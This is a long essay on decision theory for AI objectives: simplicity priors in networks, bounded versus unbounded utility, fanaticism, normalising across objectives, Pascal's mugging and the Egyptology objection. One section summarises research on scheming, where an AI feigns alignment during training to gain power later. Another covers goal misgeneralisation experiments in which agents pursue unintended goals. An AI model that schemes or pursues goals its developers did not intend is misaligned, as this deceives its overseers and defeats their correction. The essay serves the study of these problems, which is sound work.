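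Choosing the initial parameters from a wider range weakened the preference for simple functions in networks with tanh units, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Even at the widest setting, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that the network still usually produced one, and after training on half of the 128 inputs, it predicted the other half worse when the correct function was simple. Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, kept nearly the same preference at every setting. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise reports that architecture alone can explain the preference and that ReLU units seem critical to it. The paper also identifies tasks on which the preference hurts performance.

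These experiments concern classification, but the two kinds of unit also differ greatly in how they represent caps. In a network that takes a number n and returns a value, one ReLU unit can compute n. Computing min(n, N) requires a second unit that activates at N and exactly cancels the first unit's growth beyond that point, so the network must store N and match two slopes. The output of a ReLU network with one input follows a straight line beyond its last bend. It stays bounded as n grows only if that line's slope is exactly zero, which randomly chosen parameters will almost never produce unless all the units are inactive there.

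By contrast, the final layer's parameters limit how large a tanh network's output can be, so no finite tanh network computes n for every n. A single tanh unit can follow n closely at first and then level off at a ceiling set by its parameters. A simplicity prior over ReLU networks therefore favours the unbounded objective, while one over tanh networks gives it no weight. These results are harder to apply to real systems, which rarely receive an outcome as a single number and which store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format can't hold anything above about 3.4 × 10^38, so it can't hold a cap at 10^100.

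Training data can overcome a preference for simple functions, but only if the simple and complex functions fit the data differently. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it minimised the length in bits of the rule it learns plus the number of bits needed to correct that rule's predictions on each training example. A complex rule gives a smaller total than a simple one once there are enough examples on which it predicts better.

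They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort by size. The colour of a digit gave a simple but unreliable clue, its shape gave a better one, and a small watermark gave one that took many examples to learn. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, so the length depends on the learner. They used the theory to predict how many examples a network would need before it switched from one clue to another. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

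The same formula applies to a cap. Suppose the cap adds 330 bits to the rule, 1% of the training examples lie above it, and each of those takes 2 more bits to encode without the cap. The cap then shortens the encoding of the data by an average of 0.02 bits per example, so including it gives a shorter total description after 16,500 examples. If no example lies above the cap, including it never shortens the total description, however much data there is. The network then learns whichever rule is shorter in its own encoding, just as an observer of ordinary choices must rely on the prior to choose between the rules.

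*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a hope that simplicity can correct mistakes in developers' feedback to a model, because the behaviour they intend may be the simplest fit to that feedback. There is less reason for this hope when developers intend value to level off at some remote point but give no examples beyond it, because the simplest fit may then leave out the limit.

### What a shorter goal saves

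Large language models are far bigger than these networks, and a goal with a slightly shorter description may make little difference to them. Joe Carlsmith examined this in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. Some researchers expect training to favour schemers partly because so many goals can motivate scheming that one of them may be simpler than the intended goal.

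Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". The first is how short a program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the choice of language. The second, which he calls parameter simplicity, is roughly how few of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers to work with the second because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. A network that encodes its goal in fewer parameters can use the rest for something else and may earn more reward.

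He doubts that the savings are large. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty anyway, so making one of them its goal requires only a pointer to it. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient scheme can identify each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

By the same estimate, storing a patternless cap near 10^100 takes about 333 parameters, or one three-billionth of the model. Freeing so few parameters seems unlikely to improve the model's performance noticeably. Yet under the simplicity prior, 333 extra bits divide an objective's weight by 2^333.

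The two figures reflect different ways in which simplicity could matter. If training works like drawing a network at random from all those that fit the data, every extra bit a goal requires halves the share of networks that have it, so 333 bits are decisive. But 333 bits are negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees capacity. Carlsmith mentions earlier evidence from Mingard for the first possibility but says he hasn't investigated it in depth. He is also sceptical of one of its consequences, which is that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training that selected strongly for simplicity could produce a model with that goal even if all its tasks were about collecting gold coins.

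### The agent that cut down all the trees

In one experiment, an agent seems to have learned a simple goal first and added a condition later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on a ten-by-ten grid with up to ten trees. The agent got a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, and the world never reset. New trees grew faster when more were standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to let trees grow back when they are scarce.

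A single policy learned from 256 copies of this world running in parallel. At first it acted randomly and rarely chopped anything, but as it improved, it chopped trees even when only one to three remained, and most of the copies lost all their trees. Reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone. Eventually it almost never chopped when there were six or fewer trees and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other random seeds. When they set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the trees never came back.

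"Chop trees" is shorter than "chop trees when at least seven remain", which adds a condition and a number, as a cap does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found in a different setting that networks learn simpler mappings faster, which fits this reading. But Shah and colleagues designed the tree-chopping experiment to show a competent agent pursuing an unintended goal, and they didn't measure the complexity of either rule.

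The order of the evidence could also explain the order of learning. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. The agent had no evidence that it needed restraint until it was good enough at chopping to destroy the forest. A learner with no preference for simplicity might have gone through the same stages.

It is also unclear whether the agent's objective changed. An agent that wanted to chop as many trees as possible in the long run would also clear the grid if it didn't yet know how regrowth worked, and would hold back once it did. The number seven would then be part of its beliefs about the world or its planning. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour fits that goal, whether or not the system represents it internally, so their result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

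Another of their experiments fits less well with the idea that networks learn the shortest rule that works in training. An agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed them. It was trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so "prefer shields" worked about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". When tested in episodes of 200 steps, in which the monsters often ran out, the agent still collected too many shields, but fewer than if it had always preferred them. So it had learned something between the shorter rule and the longer one. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

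### The order of training

If description length alone determined what a network learned, the order of its training tasks wouldn't matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the effect of order on agents that navigated mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, usually in combinations the agent had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

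The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, though both can be described in a few words. This agrees with earlier findings about the type of image-processing network the agents used, and suggests that the relevant encoding is the network's own.

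The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. An agent continued to value features of its first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the second target's new feature less. Reversing the order of two such targets could substantially change which objects the agent preferred.

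These are small networks in artificial mazes, and none of their targets involved a quantity that could be capped. But if the pattern extends to quantities, rewarding an agent early in training for stopping at some amount could leave a limit in its behaviour that later training never removes, even if a rule without the limit would be simpler.

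## Averaging over objectives of different sizes

When neither choices nor training settle which objective is right, an agent can average the candidates. If objective Uᵢ has prior weight wᵢ, the average gives an outcome o the value

Ū(o) = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(o)

and the agent maximises the expected value of Ū. Philosophers apply the same rule to uncertainty about which moral theory is right and call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it as the default when the theories' values are comparable.

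Under a simplicity prior, an objective's influence on the average depends on its weight multiplied by the size of the utilities it assigns. As objectives become more complex, these utilities can grow much faster than the weights shrink, so the simplest objectives don't necessarily dominate.

### One large constant

Suppose an ordinary objective takes values between 0 and 1 and has nearly all the weight. A rival objective is identical except that it adds a constant term of 10^100 if some event E occurs. The rival's weight is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If E occurs, the constant term contributes

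2^−30 × 10^100 ≈ 9 × 10^90

to the average, while the ordinary objective contributes at most 1. An act that raises the probability of E by only 10^−90 therefore adds about 9 to the expected value, and the agent will give up everything the ordinary objective values to perform it.

The prior penalises the constant, but far too little to offset its size. Cancelling a factor of 10^100 would take about 332 extra bits of description, but describing 10^100 takes only a few dozen bits in most ordinary languages.

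Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The robot can see one person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that assigns −1 to going left and −2 to going right, and 1% credence in a duty-based theory that assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it is almost sure of favors going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this weighted average is fanatical to the highest degree their definition allows.

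In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example that is closer to the constant of 10^100. Someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both views value a life equally, the average weighted by confidence counts a lie as about as bad as 10^94 deaths, so the person shouldn't lie even to save billions of people.

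### The sum over all constants

An agent with a simplicity prior has to consider every constant, not just one. A program for the objective with constant B needs a description of B and a fixed amount of other code, so its weight is at least 2^−K(B), up to a fixed factor. If E occurs, the constants together contribute at least

Σ B × 2^−K(B)

up to the same factor. This sum is infinite, and the powers of two are enough to show it. A program can print 2^k from a description of k, which takes at most 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant c. The term for B = 2^k is therefore at least 2^−c × 2^k / k². Leaving out the fixed factor 2^−c, that is about 10^26 for k = 100 and 4 × 10^55 for k = 200, and it keeps growing.

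Excluding round numbers wouldn't help, because each number with L binary digits contributes at least 1/(2L²), up to a fixed factor, and there are 2^(L − 1) such numbers.

Every objective in this sum is bounded, which is all that de Blanc's theorem requires of an agent with a single objective. Separate bounds aren't enough when the agent averages over objectives. If every objective stays between −b and b on one scale, the average does too, but the bounds here have no common limit.

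If the only uncertain constants were bonuses for E, the agent would make E as probable as possible and use everything else to break ties. But adding a minus sign to a program turns the bonus into a penalty, and other programs attach constants to other events. The expected difference in utility between two acts then includes infinite gains and infinite losses, so it is undefined.

A harsher penalty for length doesn't solve the problem either. Let g(L) be the weight of an L-bit description, where g is any positive, computable function that decreases as L grows. For each L, consider a whole number just above 1/g(L). A program can compute this number from L, so its description takes about 2 log₂ L bits plus a constant, which is less than L once L is large. Its weight is then at least g(L), so its term in the sum is at least 1. Since there are infinitely many such terms, the sum diverges.

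A prior that depends on B itself can keep the sum finite. With weights proportional to 1/B³, for example, the terms shrink like 1/B². But this prior gives B = 10^100 a weight of about 10^−300, or 2^−997, even though 10^100 has a short description, so it is no longer a simplicity prior. An agent with a simplicity prior needs a common bound or a way to put the objectives on a common scale.

### Whether higher stakes favour the unbounded hypothesis

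In 2008, a commenter on *Trust in Bayes*, a blog post about McGee's sure-loss bets, raised the same problem about his own values. He couldn't tell by introspection whether his utility function was bounded, and he asked whether he should assume it was unbounded unless he was certain otherwise, because much more would be at stake if it were. In a later forum discussion, someone argued that even a tiny probability of having an unbounded utility function must be multiplied by infinity, so nobody could be certain enough of a bound to refuse a Pascal's mugger.

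Another participant answered that this argument relies on the unbounded function to evaluate both hypotheses. Under a bounded function, an infinite payoff is worth no more than a large finite one, and refusing the mugger is better. One could therefore argue just as well for always assuming a bound. He thought using either function to decide between them amounted to giving that function a probability of 1.

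He is right that the stakes are not evidence about which utility function somebody has. But they could still matter to a decision, and averaging lets them do so without changing the probabilities. The average still needs an exchange rate between the two functions. If a unit of the good has the same value under n and under min(n, 10^100) up to the cap, then more is at stake under n in gambles beyond the cap. That comparison doesn't come from the unbounded function alone, but neither function requires it, since rescaling either one leaves its preferences unchanged.

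No finite exchange rate can make an infinite expected value finite, but infinite expected values don't favour paying the mugger. Under a simplicity prior over worlds, refusing and paying both have infinite expected value for the objective n, so including it makes the average infinite for both acts. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about moral theories on which some acts are infinitely wrong. For any act, an agent should have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and some in another on which it is infinitely right, so the average is undefined. They think that whatever solves fanaticism under uncertainty about the world should also be used for moral theories, and that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

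### Where a common unit could come from

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging the values of different theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. If one theory values only happiness and another only virtue, neither specifies how much happiness is worth a given amount of virtue.

Using something the theories agree about as a common unit can fail, because different points of agreement can give different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years, while a utilitarian counts the years. A drug that gives a 16-year-old nine more years is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. For a 64-year-old, the values are √73 − √64, or about 0.54,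 and 9. Both theories hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so either age group could supply the unit. But one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units if saving a 16-year-old is assumed to have the same value in both theories, and about 16.5 if saving a 64-year-old is.

The running examples give mixed results on this test. The objectives n and min(n, N) assign the same gain to every unit up to N, so any of those units gives the same exchange rate. With the saturating objective n/(n + s), the gain per unit falls from about 1/s for the first unit to about 1/(4s) near n = s. Matching it to n therefore means multiplying it by s at the start but by 4s near n = s.

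The choice of scale matters far more for a constant term. If the ordinary objective and its rival value ordinary units equally, the rival's constant of 10^100 dominates the average. If the agent scales the rival down until its constant is worth one ordinary unit, the constant adds at most 2^−30 of a unit to the average, which is negligible.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence between such comparisons. Suppose the agent gives a 1% probability to a comparison on which a unit under the ordinary objective is worth as much as the rival's constant. Averaged over the comparisons, that unit is worth at least 0.01 × 10^100 = 10^98 and the constant is worth 9 × 10^90, so the ordinary objective easily outweighs the rival.

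But an exchange rate is also a number, and a simplicity prior over exchange rates brings back the original problem. The average rate, Σ x × 2^−K(x), is infinite. So an agent that is unsure how to compare two objectives can get an undefined average even if neither objective ever exceeds 1.

### Dividing by the range

Range normalisation rescales each bounded objective so that its values run from 0 to 1. Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories, and economists know it as the zero-one rule. The rescaling removes the divergence because the objective containing B contributes at most its weight, however large B is, and the weights sum to at most 1.

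Normalisation can't rescale the objective n, because its range is infinite, and dividing by ever larger numbers would reduce the value of every finite amount to zero in the limit. Normalisation does work for the capped and saturating objectives, whose ranges are finite. But each unit in min(n, 10^100) is then worth only 10^−100, with the strange result that an objective with a tiny cap can outweigh one with an enormous cap.

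Suppose the cap of 10^100 has nearly all the weight and a cap of 1,000 has a weight of only 2^−100. The agent chooses between 1,000 units for certain and an even chance of 3,000 or nothing. Under the larger cap, the gamble is better by 500 units, which contributes 5 × 10^−98 to the average. Under the smaller cap, the sure thing is better by half the range, which contributes about 4 × 10^−31. The agent therefore refuses the gamble because of an objective it considers almost certainly wrong.

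Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation because of a similar case. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The theory that forbids lying puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its range, so the difference between lying and not lying spans that whole range, while saving her family spans only a tiny part of the utilitarian range. They calculate that, under range normalisation, she shouldn't lie even if her credence in the absolute ban is only 0.000001%.

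Lockhart's version normalises separately within each decision. This makes the objective n usable, because any menu of finitely many acts with finite expected values has a finite range. But it can lead to cycles. When there are only two options, they differ by exactly 1 after normalisation under every objective that isn't indifferent between them, so the decision becomes a weighted majority vote. If three equally weighted objectives give the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

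Some AI researchers normalise by what an agent can achieve. *MORAL* (2022), a method for training an agent on several learned reward functions, divides each function by the absolute value of the total reward earned by the best policy for that function. The divisor is finite for n when the agent can collect only finitely many units. But adding a constant to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode changes the divisor without changing which policy is best.

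### Dividing by the spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which rescales each objective so that its values across the possible options have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. They argue that this gives equally probable theories an equal say. For finitely many options, they treat an objective as a point with one coordinate per option, and they measure its influence by its distance from the nearest objective that is indifferent between all the options. The conclusion depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

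The method needs a probability that the agent will face each option. They suggest taking these probabilities from the agent's fundamental prior, which is what it believed before it had any evidence. The scales then stay the same as the agent learns.

Normalising each objective to a variance of 1 also stops the sum over constants from diverging. If an option has prior probability q and lies z standard deviations from an objective's mean, it contributes q × z² to the variance, so z is at most 1/√q. This limit applies to every objective, so the average is finite for any option with positive prior probability. But it can still be very large. Suppose only a fraction q of the options bring about E. Ignoring the ordinary part of the objective, the constant term has a standard deviation of B × √(q(1 − q)), so after normalisation E is worth 1/√(q(1 − q)), which depends on how rare E is and not on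 B. If q is 1%, E is worth about 10, and a weight of 2^−30 makes that negligible. If q is 10^−30, E is worth 10^15, and it still contributes about 930,000 after the same weighting.

In the running examples, the result depends on the prior over options. Suppose the options are definite amounts of the good, spread evenly from 0 to 10,000 units. The objective with a cap of 10^100 then has a standard deviation of about 2,900, and the one with a cap of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 176. In the choice that went wrong under range normalisation, the smaller cap's preference is now about 16 times as strong as the larger cap's, but this can't make up for its weight of 2^−100, so the agent takes the gamble.

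A simplicity prior over amounts reverses this result. Amounts above 10^100 then have a combined probability of at least about 1/665, up to a fixed factor, so the standard deviation of min(n, 10^100) is at least around 10^100/26, again up to a fixed factor. Ordinary units become almost worthless under this objective, as they did under range normalisation. The objective n has no finite variance, because its mean is Σ n × 2^−K(n), the sum that diverged for constants. Under the earlier planet prior, which gives n units a probability of 2^−n, its variance is 2. The prior over the situations an agent might face therefore determines how much influence each objective has.

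### Votes, medians and bargains

One reply to the 2008 question proposed choosing the most credible utility functions and giving each an equal vote, though its author considered this a muddled compromise. Weighting the votes by the prior would at least preserve the difference between probable and improbable objectives. Either way, an objective with a constant of 10^100 has no more influence than one with a constant of 1. The objective n can also be given a vote without ruining the result. If it gives every act infinite expected value, its vote can be treated as an abstention.

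Votes don't account for how much better one option is than another under each objective. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory values acts A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible theory values them at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule gives each act one point for every act a theory ranks below it, so all three tie with two points. But B is clearly the best compromise, since it is nearly as good as the best act under both theories.

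Szabo and colleagues keep the numbers but replace the average with a weighted median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. With either method, the firefighting robot can ignore its 1% theory. They prove that choosing the highest median is never fanatical under their definition. Both methods also give finite results for the sum over constants, because constants above a large enough threshold have very little combined weight.

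Unlike the average, however, the median can rank acts differently when an objective's zero point changes. Suppose three equally weighted objectives assign act A values of 0, 5 and 10 and act B values of 1, 4 and 11. The medians are 5 and 4, so A wins. Adding 100 to both of the second objective's values doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the medians become 10 and 11, so B wins. Szabo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the theories already share a scale and a zero point.

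Bargaining doesn't require objectives to share a scale. The weighted form of John Nash's bargaining solution measures each objective's gain relative to its value if there is no agreement, raises that gain to the power of the objective's weight, and chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying an objective by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change. If an objective has a weight of 2^−30, multiplying its gain by 10^100 increases the product by only about 0.00002%. But the result depends on what counts as having no agreement, and even an objective with almost no weight can rule out an option, because the product is zero if any objective gains nothing.

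### Following the most probable objective

An agent can also avoid comparing units by following the single objective with the most weight, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The usual objection is that this rule ignores the stakes. An agent with 51% credence in one theory follows it even when the option it recommends is barely better by that theory and much worse by its rival. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that "barely" and "much" already assume a common unit.

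The rule picks n over the very large caps in most ordinary languages, because n has more weight than any one of them. The caps together may have more weight than n, so the choice depends on whether they count as one objective or many. Gustafsson discusses a principle that treats two theories as versions of one only if the agent is certain it will never face a situation where they require different acts. An agent that gives positive probability to every computable world can't rule out such a situation for n and min(n, 10^100), so the two count as separate under this principle.

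William MacAskill objects that a person might be almost sure of prioritarianism but divide that credence among many versions of it, leaving utilitarianism as the most credible single theory. Gustafsson answers that a theory with an arbitrary element may deserve this disadvantage. A simplicity prior similarly penalizes a cap at a number with no pattern. But if the rule picks n and the agent also has a simplicity prior over worlds, n gives the agent no way to choose between acts.

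Gustafsson rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and the agent is about to get news that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. The agent will then choose between an act worth 5 by the theory the news favours and 1 by the other, and an act worth 4 by both. My Favourite Theory selects the first act whichever theory the news favours. If either theory is correct, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so by that theory the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. Always taking the second act is worth 4. The agent's plan is therefore worse by both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing values between them. He argues that the Borda rule and variance normalisation have the same problem.

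A weighted average with a fixed exchange rate avoids the mistake in this example. Suppose one unit of the second theory is worth x units of the first. After news favouring the first theory, the agent takes the first act only if x is below 1/2. After news favouring the second theory, it takes the first act only if x is above 2. No exchange rate satisfies both conditions.

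## Whether a very large bound acts differently from no bound

Suppose an agent with the objective min(n, N) can give up one unit for a chance p of reaching the cap N. That chance is worth about p × N units, so the agent accepts the trade whenever p is greater than 1/N. If N = 10^100, it accepts any chance better than 1 in 10^100. An agent with the objective n has no such threshold, because a large enough prize makes up for any p above zero.

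Under a simplicity prior over worlds, if a world where the payment works takes L more bits to describe than the ordinary world, the odds on it are about 2^−L. The agent ignores it only if L is above the threshold of log₂ N bits.

| Cap N | Extra bits beyond which the agent ignores a claim |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^10 | 33 |
| 10^80 | 266 |
| 10^100 | 332 |
| Step count of the record six-state machine | a tower of exponents about one ten shorter than the cap |

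Very few claims are improbable enough for the agent with utility capped at 10^100 to ignore. It still pursues a prize of maximum utility that depends on winning a one-in-a-million lottery sixteen times in a row. If it gives a promise of maximum utility a weight of 2^−100, that promise is worth about 8 × 10^69 units of expected utility.

Remote possibilities can dominate the agent's choice even if nobody has promised it anything. A program could run ordinary physics until tomorrow and then, if the agent has performed some particular act, fill the universe with what the agent values. If utility is capped at 10^100 units and the additional instructions take 200 bits, this possibility adds about 6 × 10^39 units to the act's expected value, far more than any ordinary consideration. The cap keeps every expected value finite, but remote possibilities still determine which act has the highest one.

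### Pascal's mugging

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives a version of Pascal's mugging in which the mugger threatens to step outside the simulation we live in and create a vast number of suffering people unless he gets five dollars. If the victim has an unbounded objective and thinks the story is too improbable to justify paying, the mugger can name a larger number, since even 3↑↑↑3 has a short description.

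The mugger gains nothing by promising a capped agent more than the cap. But if five dollars buys one unit of the good and the cap is 10^100 units, a promise of 10^100 units is enough unless the agent thinks the mugger's chance of delivering is below 1 in 10^100. The mugger doesn't have to know where the cap is, because he can offer as much as the agent is able to value. The essay says that an agent with a bounded utility function can't be exploited this way, but that is true only if the bound is low enough that even the largest promise has an expected value below that of the five dollars.

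The essay also mentions a policy of never giving in to threats, which gives people less reason to make them. This doesn't help against a mugger who enjoys mugging for its own sake, as the essay notes, or against one who offers a reward.

A common answer is that the mugger's story is one of many equally unlikely stories, some of which reward refusing. Under the objective n, paying and refusing then both have infinite expected value. A capped agent can compare the two options, but the five dollars matter only if the large payoffs cancel almost exactly. If paying gives a 3 × 10^−60 chance of reaching the cap and refusing gives a 2 × 10^−60 chance, paying is better by 10^40 units. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the agent's choice would depend on errors in its estimates.

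### Where to put the bound

A much lower cap would stop the mugger. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a large problem no more than a small one, while an enormous bound would be indistinguishable in practice from no bound. The author replied that his own bound is very high, above his hopes for humanity's future with superintelligent AI, but not wildly higher, and that he hadn't meant the essay as practical advice. If those hopes amount to 10^30 happy lives, his threshold is about 100 bits.

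In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. An agent whose utility is capped at 10^100 lives values infinitely many lives at 10^100, so it is indifferent at these odds. At any better odds, it funds the research and lets the person die. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high bound can still give verdicts that seem fanatical. In one of her examples, a charity has a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 people. The agent capped at 10^100 prefers this charity to one that saves one person for certain, while an agent capped at 10^10 doesn't.

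But an agent with the lower cap, which stops counting at 10^10 lives, values a future with ten billion people and one with a trillion equally. Many people think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Anyone who accepts that argument needs a high bound, and as another forum participant pointed out, a bound that high already leaves an agent vulnerable to muggers.

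Wilkinson argues that no bound is high enough to avoid this problem. He thinks that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same positive number shouldn't change which gamble is better, a principle he calls Scale Independence. The agent capped at 10^100 prefers an even chance of 3,000 units to 1,000 for certain, but refuses the same gamble when every amount is 10^97 times larger. A very large cap limits such violations to stakes far larger than ordinary ones, but doesn't eliminate them.

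The best case for a modest bound uses a curve instead of a cap. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested the function

U(n) = 1 − exp(−n/s)

where exp(−x) is e^−x, which falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows. The function reaches 0.63 at n = s and 0.99995 at n = 10s, but it never stops rising, so a trillion people are always better than ten billion. With s = 10^10, the second million units add 99.99% as much as the first million, so the agent's ordinary decisions are almost the same as under the objective n.

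The agent also ignores most muggers. If it has n units, losing one lowers its utility by about exp(−n/s)/s, while gaining the maximum would raise it by exp(−n/s). It therefore gives up one unit for a chance p of the maximum only if p is greater than about 1/s, or one in ten billion. The factor exp(−n/s) cancels, so the threshold is the same however much the agent has.

This cancellation also answers a worry from the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*. One participant fears that an agent close to its maximum utility would care less and less about each new thing, ending in what he calls "utility death". Each new unit does add less utility under Kosoy's function, but an agent's choices depend on the ratios between utility differences, which stay the same when every difference shrinks by the same factor. The worry does apply to an agent with a cap, which is indifferent to everything beyond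 it.

### Threats near the ceiling

Kosoy's function handles promises better than threats. A forum participant described a civilisation whose population is 2T, where T is already close to the ceiling. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a disaster will destroy all but four of its worlds, and the only way to prevent it is to sacrifice half the population.

Suppose s is 10^10, T is 120 billion (so T = 12s), and the disaster would leave a negligible number of survivors. Going from 2T to T lowers the agent's utility from 1 − exp(−24) to 1 − exp(−12), a loss of about 6 × 10^−6. The disaster would lower utility by nearly 1, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of it lowers expected utility by about 10^−5. Because this second loss is larger, the agent sacrifices 120 billion people to avoid the risk. An agent that counted every life equally would sacrifice at most 2.4 million, the expected number of deaths from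 the disaster.

The participant concluded that anyone could get an innocent person killed by telling the agent that this person was about to destroy civilisation and could be stopped only by being killed immediately. Kosoy replied that an agent with any sensible objective, bounded or not, would accept a few deaths to avert an unlikely threat to a large enough civilisation. That is correct, but the bound greatly lowers the probability required. With 240 billion people alive, an agent that counts lives equally kills the accused if the accusation has a probability above about 4 × 10^−12, compared with about 4 × 10^−21 for an agent with Kosoy's function.

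The agent that counts lives equally ignores accusations that take more than 38 bits to specify, while the bounded agent ignores only those that take more than 68. So a mugger can sway the bounded agent more easily with threats, even though its bound protects it from promises that take more than 33 bits.

Raising s to 10^20 would keep 240 billion people far from the ceiling and make the sacrifice unacceptable, but promises of up to 66 bits would then sway the agent. Kosoy also replied that the effect disappears if the agent adds up value over all possible universes, weighted by their simplicity. Utility then levels off only at their combined capacity, of which one civilisation takes up little. This seems to give up the modest bound, since the ceiling is again far above what one civilisation could reach.

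### What happened in ancient Egypt

An agent with a bounded objective may also need to know how much of the good already exists in places and times it can't affect. Suppose its cap is N lives, counting everyone who has ever lived, and it must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 3,000 and otherwise nobody. If the total so far is N − 3,000, all 3,000 would count, so the gamble is better. If the total is N − 1,000, only 1,000 of them would count, so the certain option is better. Learning that ancient Egypt had 2,000 more inhabitants than historians thought could therefore reverse the agent's choice.

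Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. They first raised it against theories in which the case for having a child depends on the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived, including the ancient Egyptians. Wilkinson extends it to decisions under risk. He thinks an agent's ranking of its options shouldn't depend on events that are the same whichever option it chooses, and he names bounded utility functions among the views that break this rule.

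How badly they break it depends on the function's shape. Suppose b units exist whatever the agent does, and its choice adds n more.

| Objective over the total | How the agent ranks gambles over n |
|---|---|
| min(b + n, N), with b below N | as if its objective were min(n, N − b) |
| (b + n)/(b + n + s) | as if its objective were n/(n + s + b) |
| 1 − exp(−(b + n)/s) | as if its objective were 1 − exp(−n/s) |

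Subtracting b gives the first line. For the second, the gain from adding n units is n × s/((b + s)(b + n + s)), a constant times n/(n + s + b). For the third, exp(−(b + n)/s) equals exp(−b/s) × exp(−n/s), so the existing units only rescale and shift the function.

An agent with Kosoy's function can therefore ignore Egypt, even if it is unsure how many units exist elsewhere, as long as that number is independent of the gamble's outcome. By a standard result, only linear and exponential utility functions allow this, and of these only the exponential is bounded above.

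The escape creates another problem if n can be negative, for example because it counts happy lives minus miserable ones. At n = −100s, Kosoy's function is about −3 × 10^43, and it falls without limit as n decreases, so a tiny chance of enough misery outweighs everything else. Adding a lower bound would change the function's shape, and then Egypt would matter again. Kosonen mentions a related theorem that principles of this kind lead to fanaticism about either very good outcomes or very bad ones.

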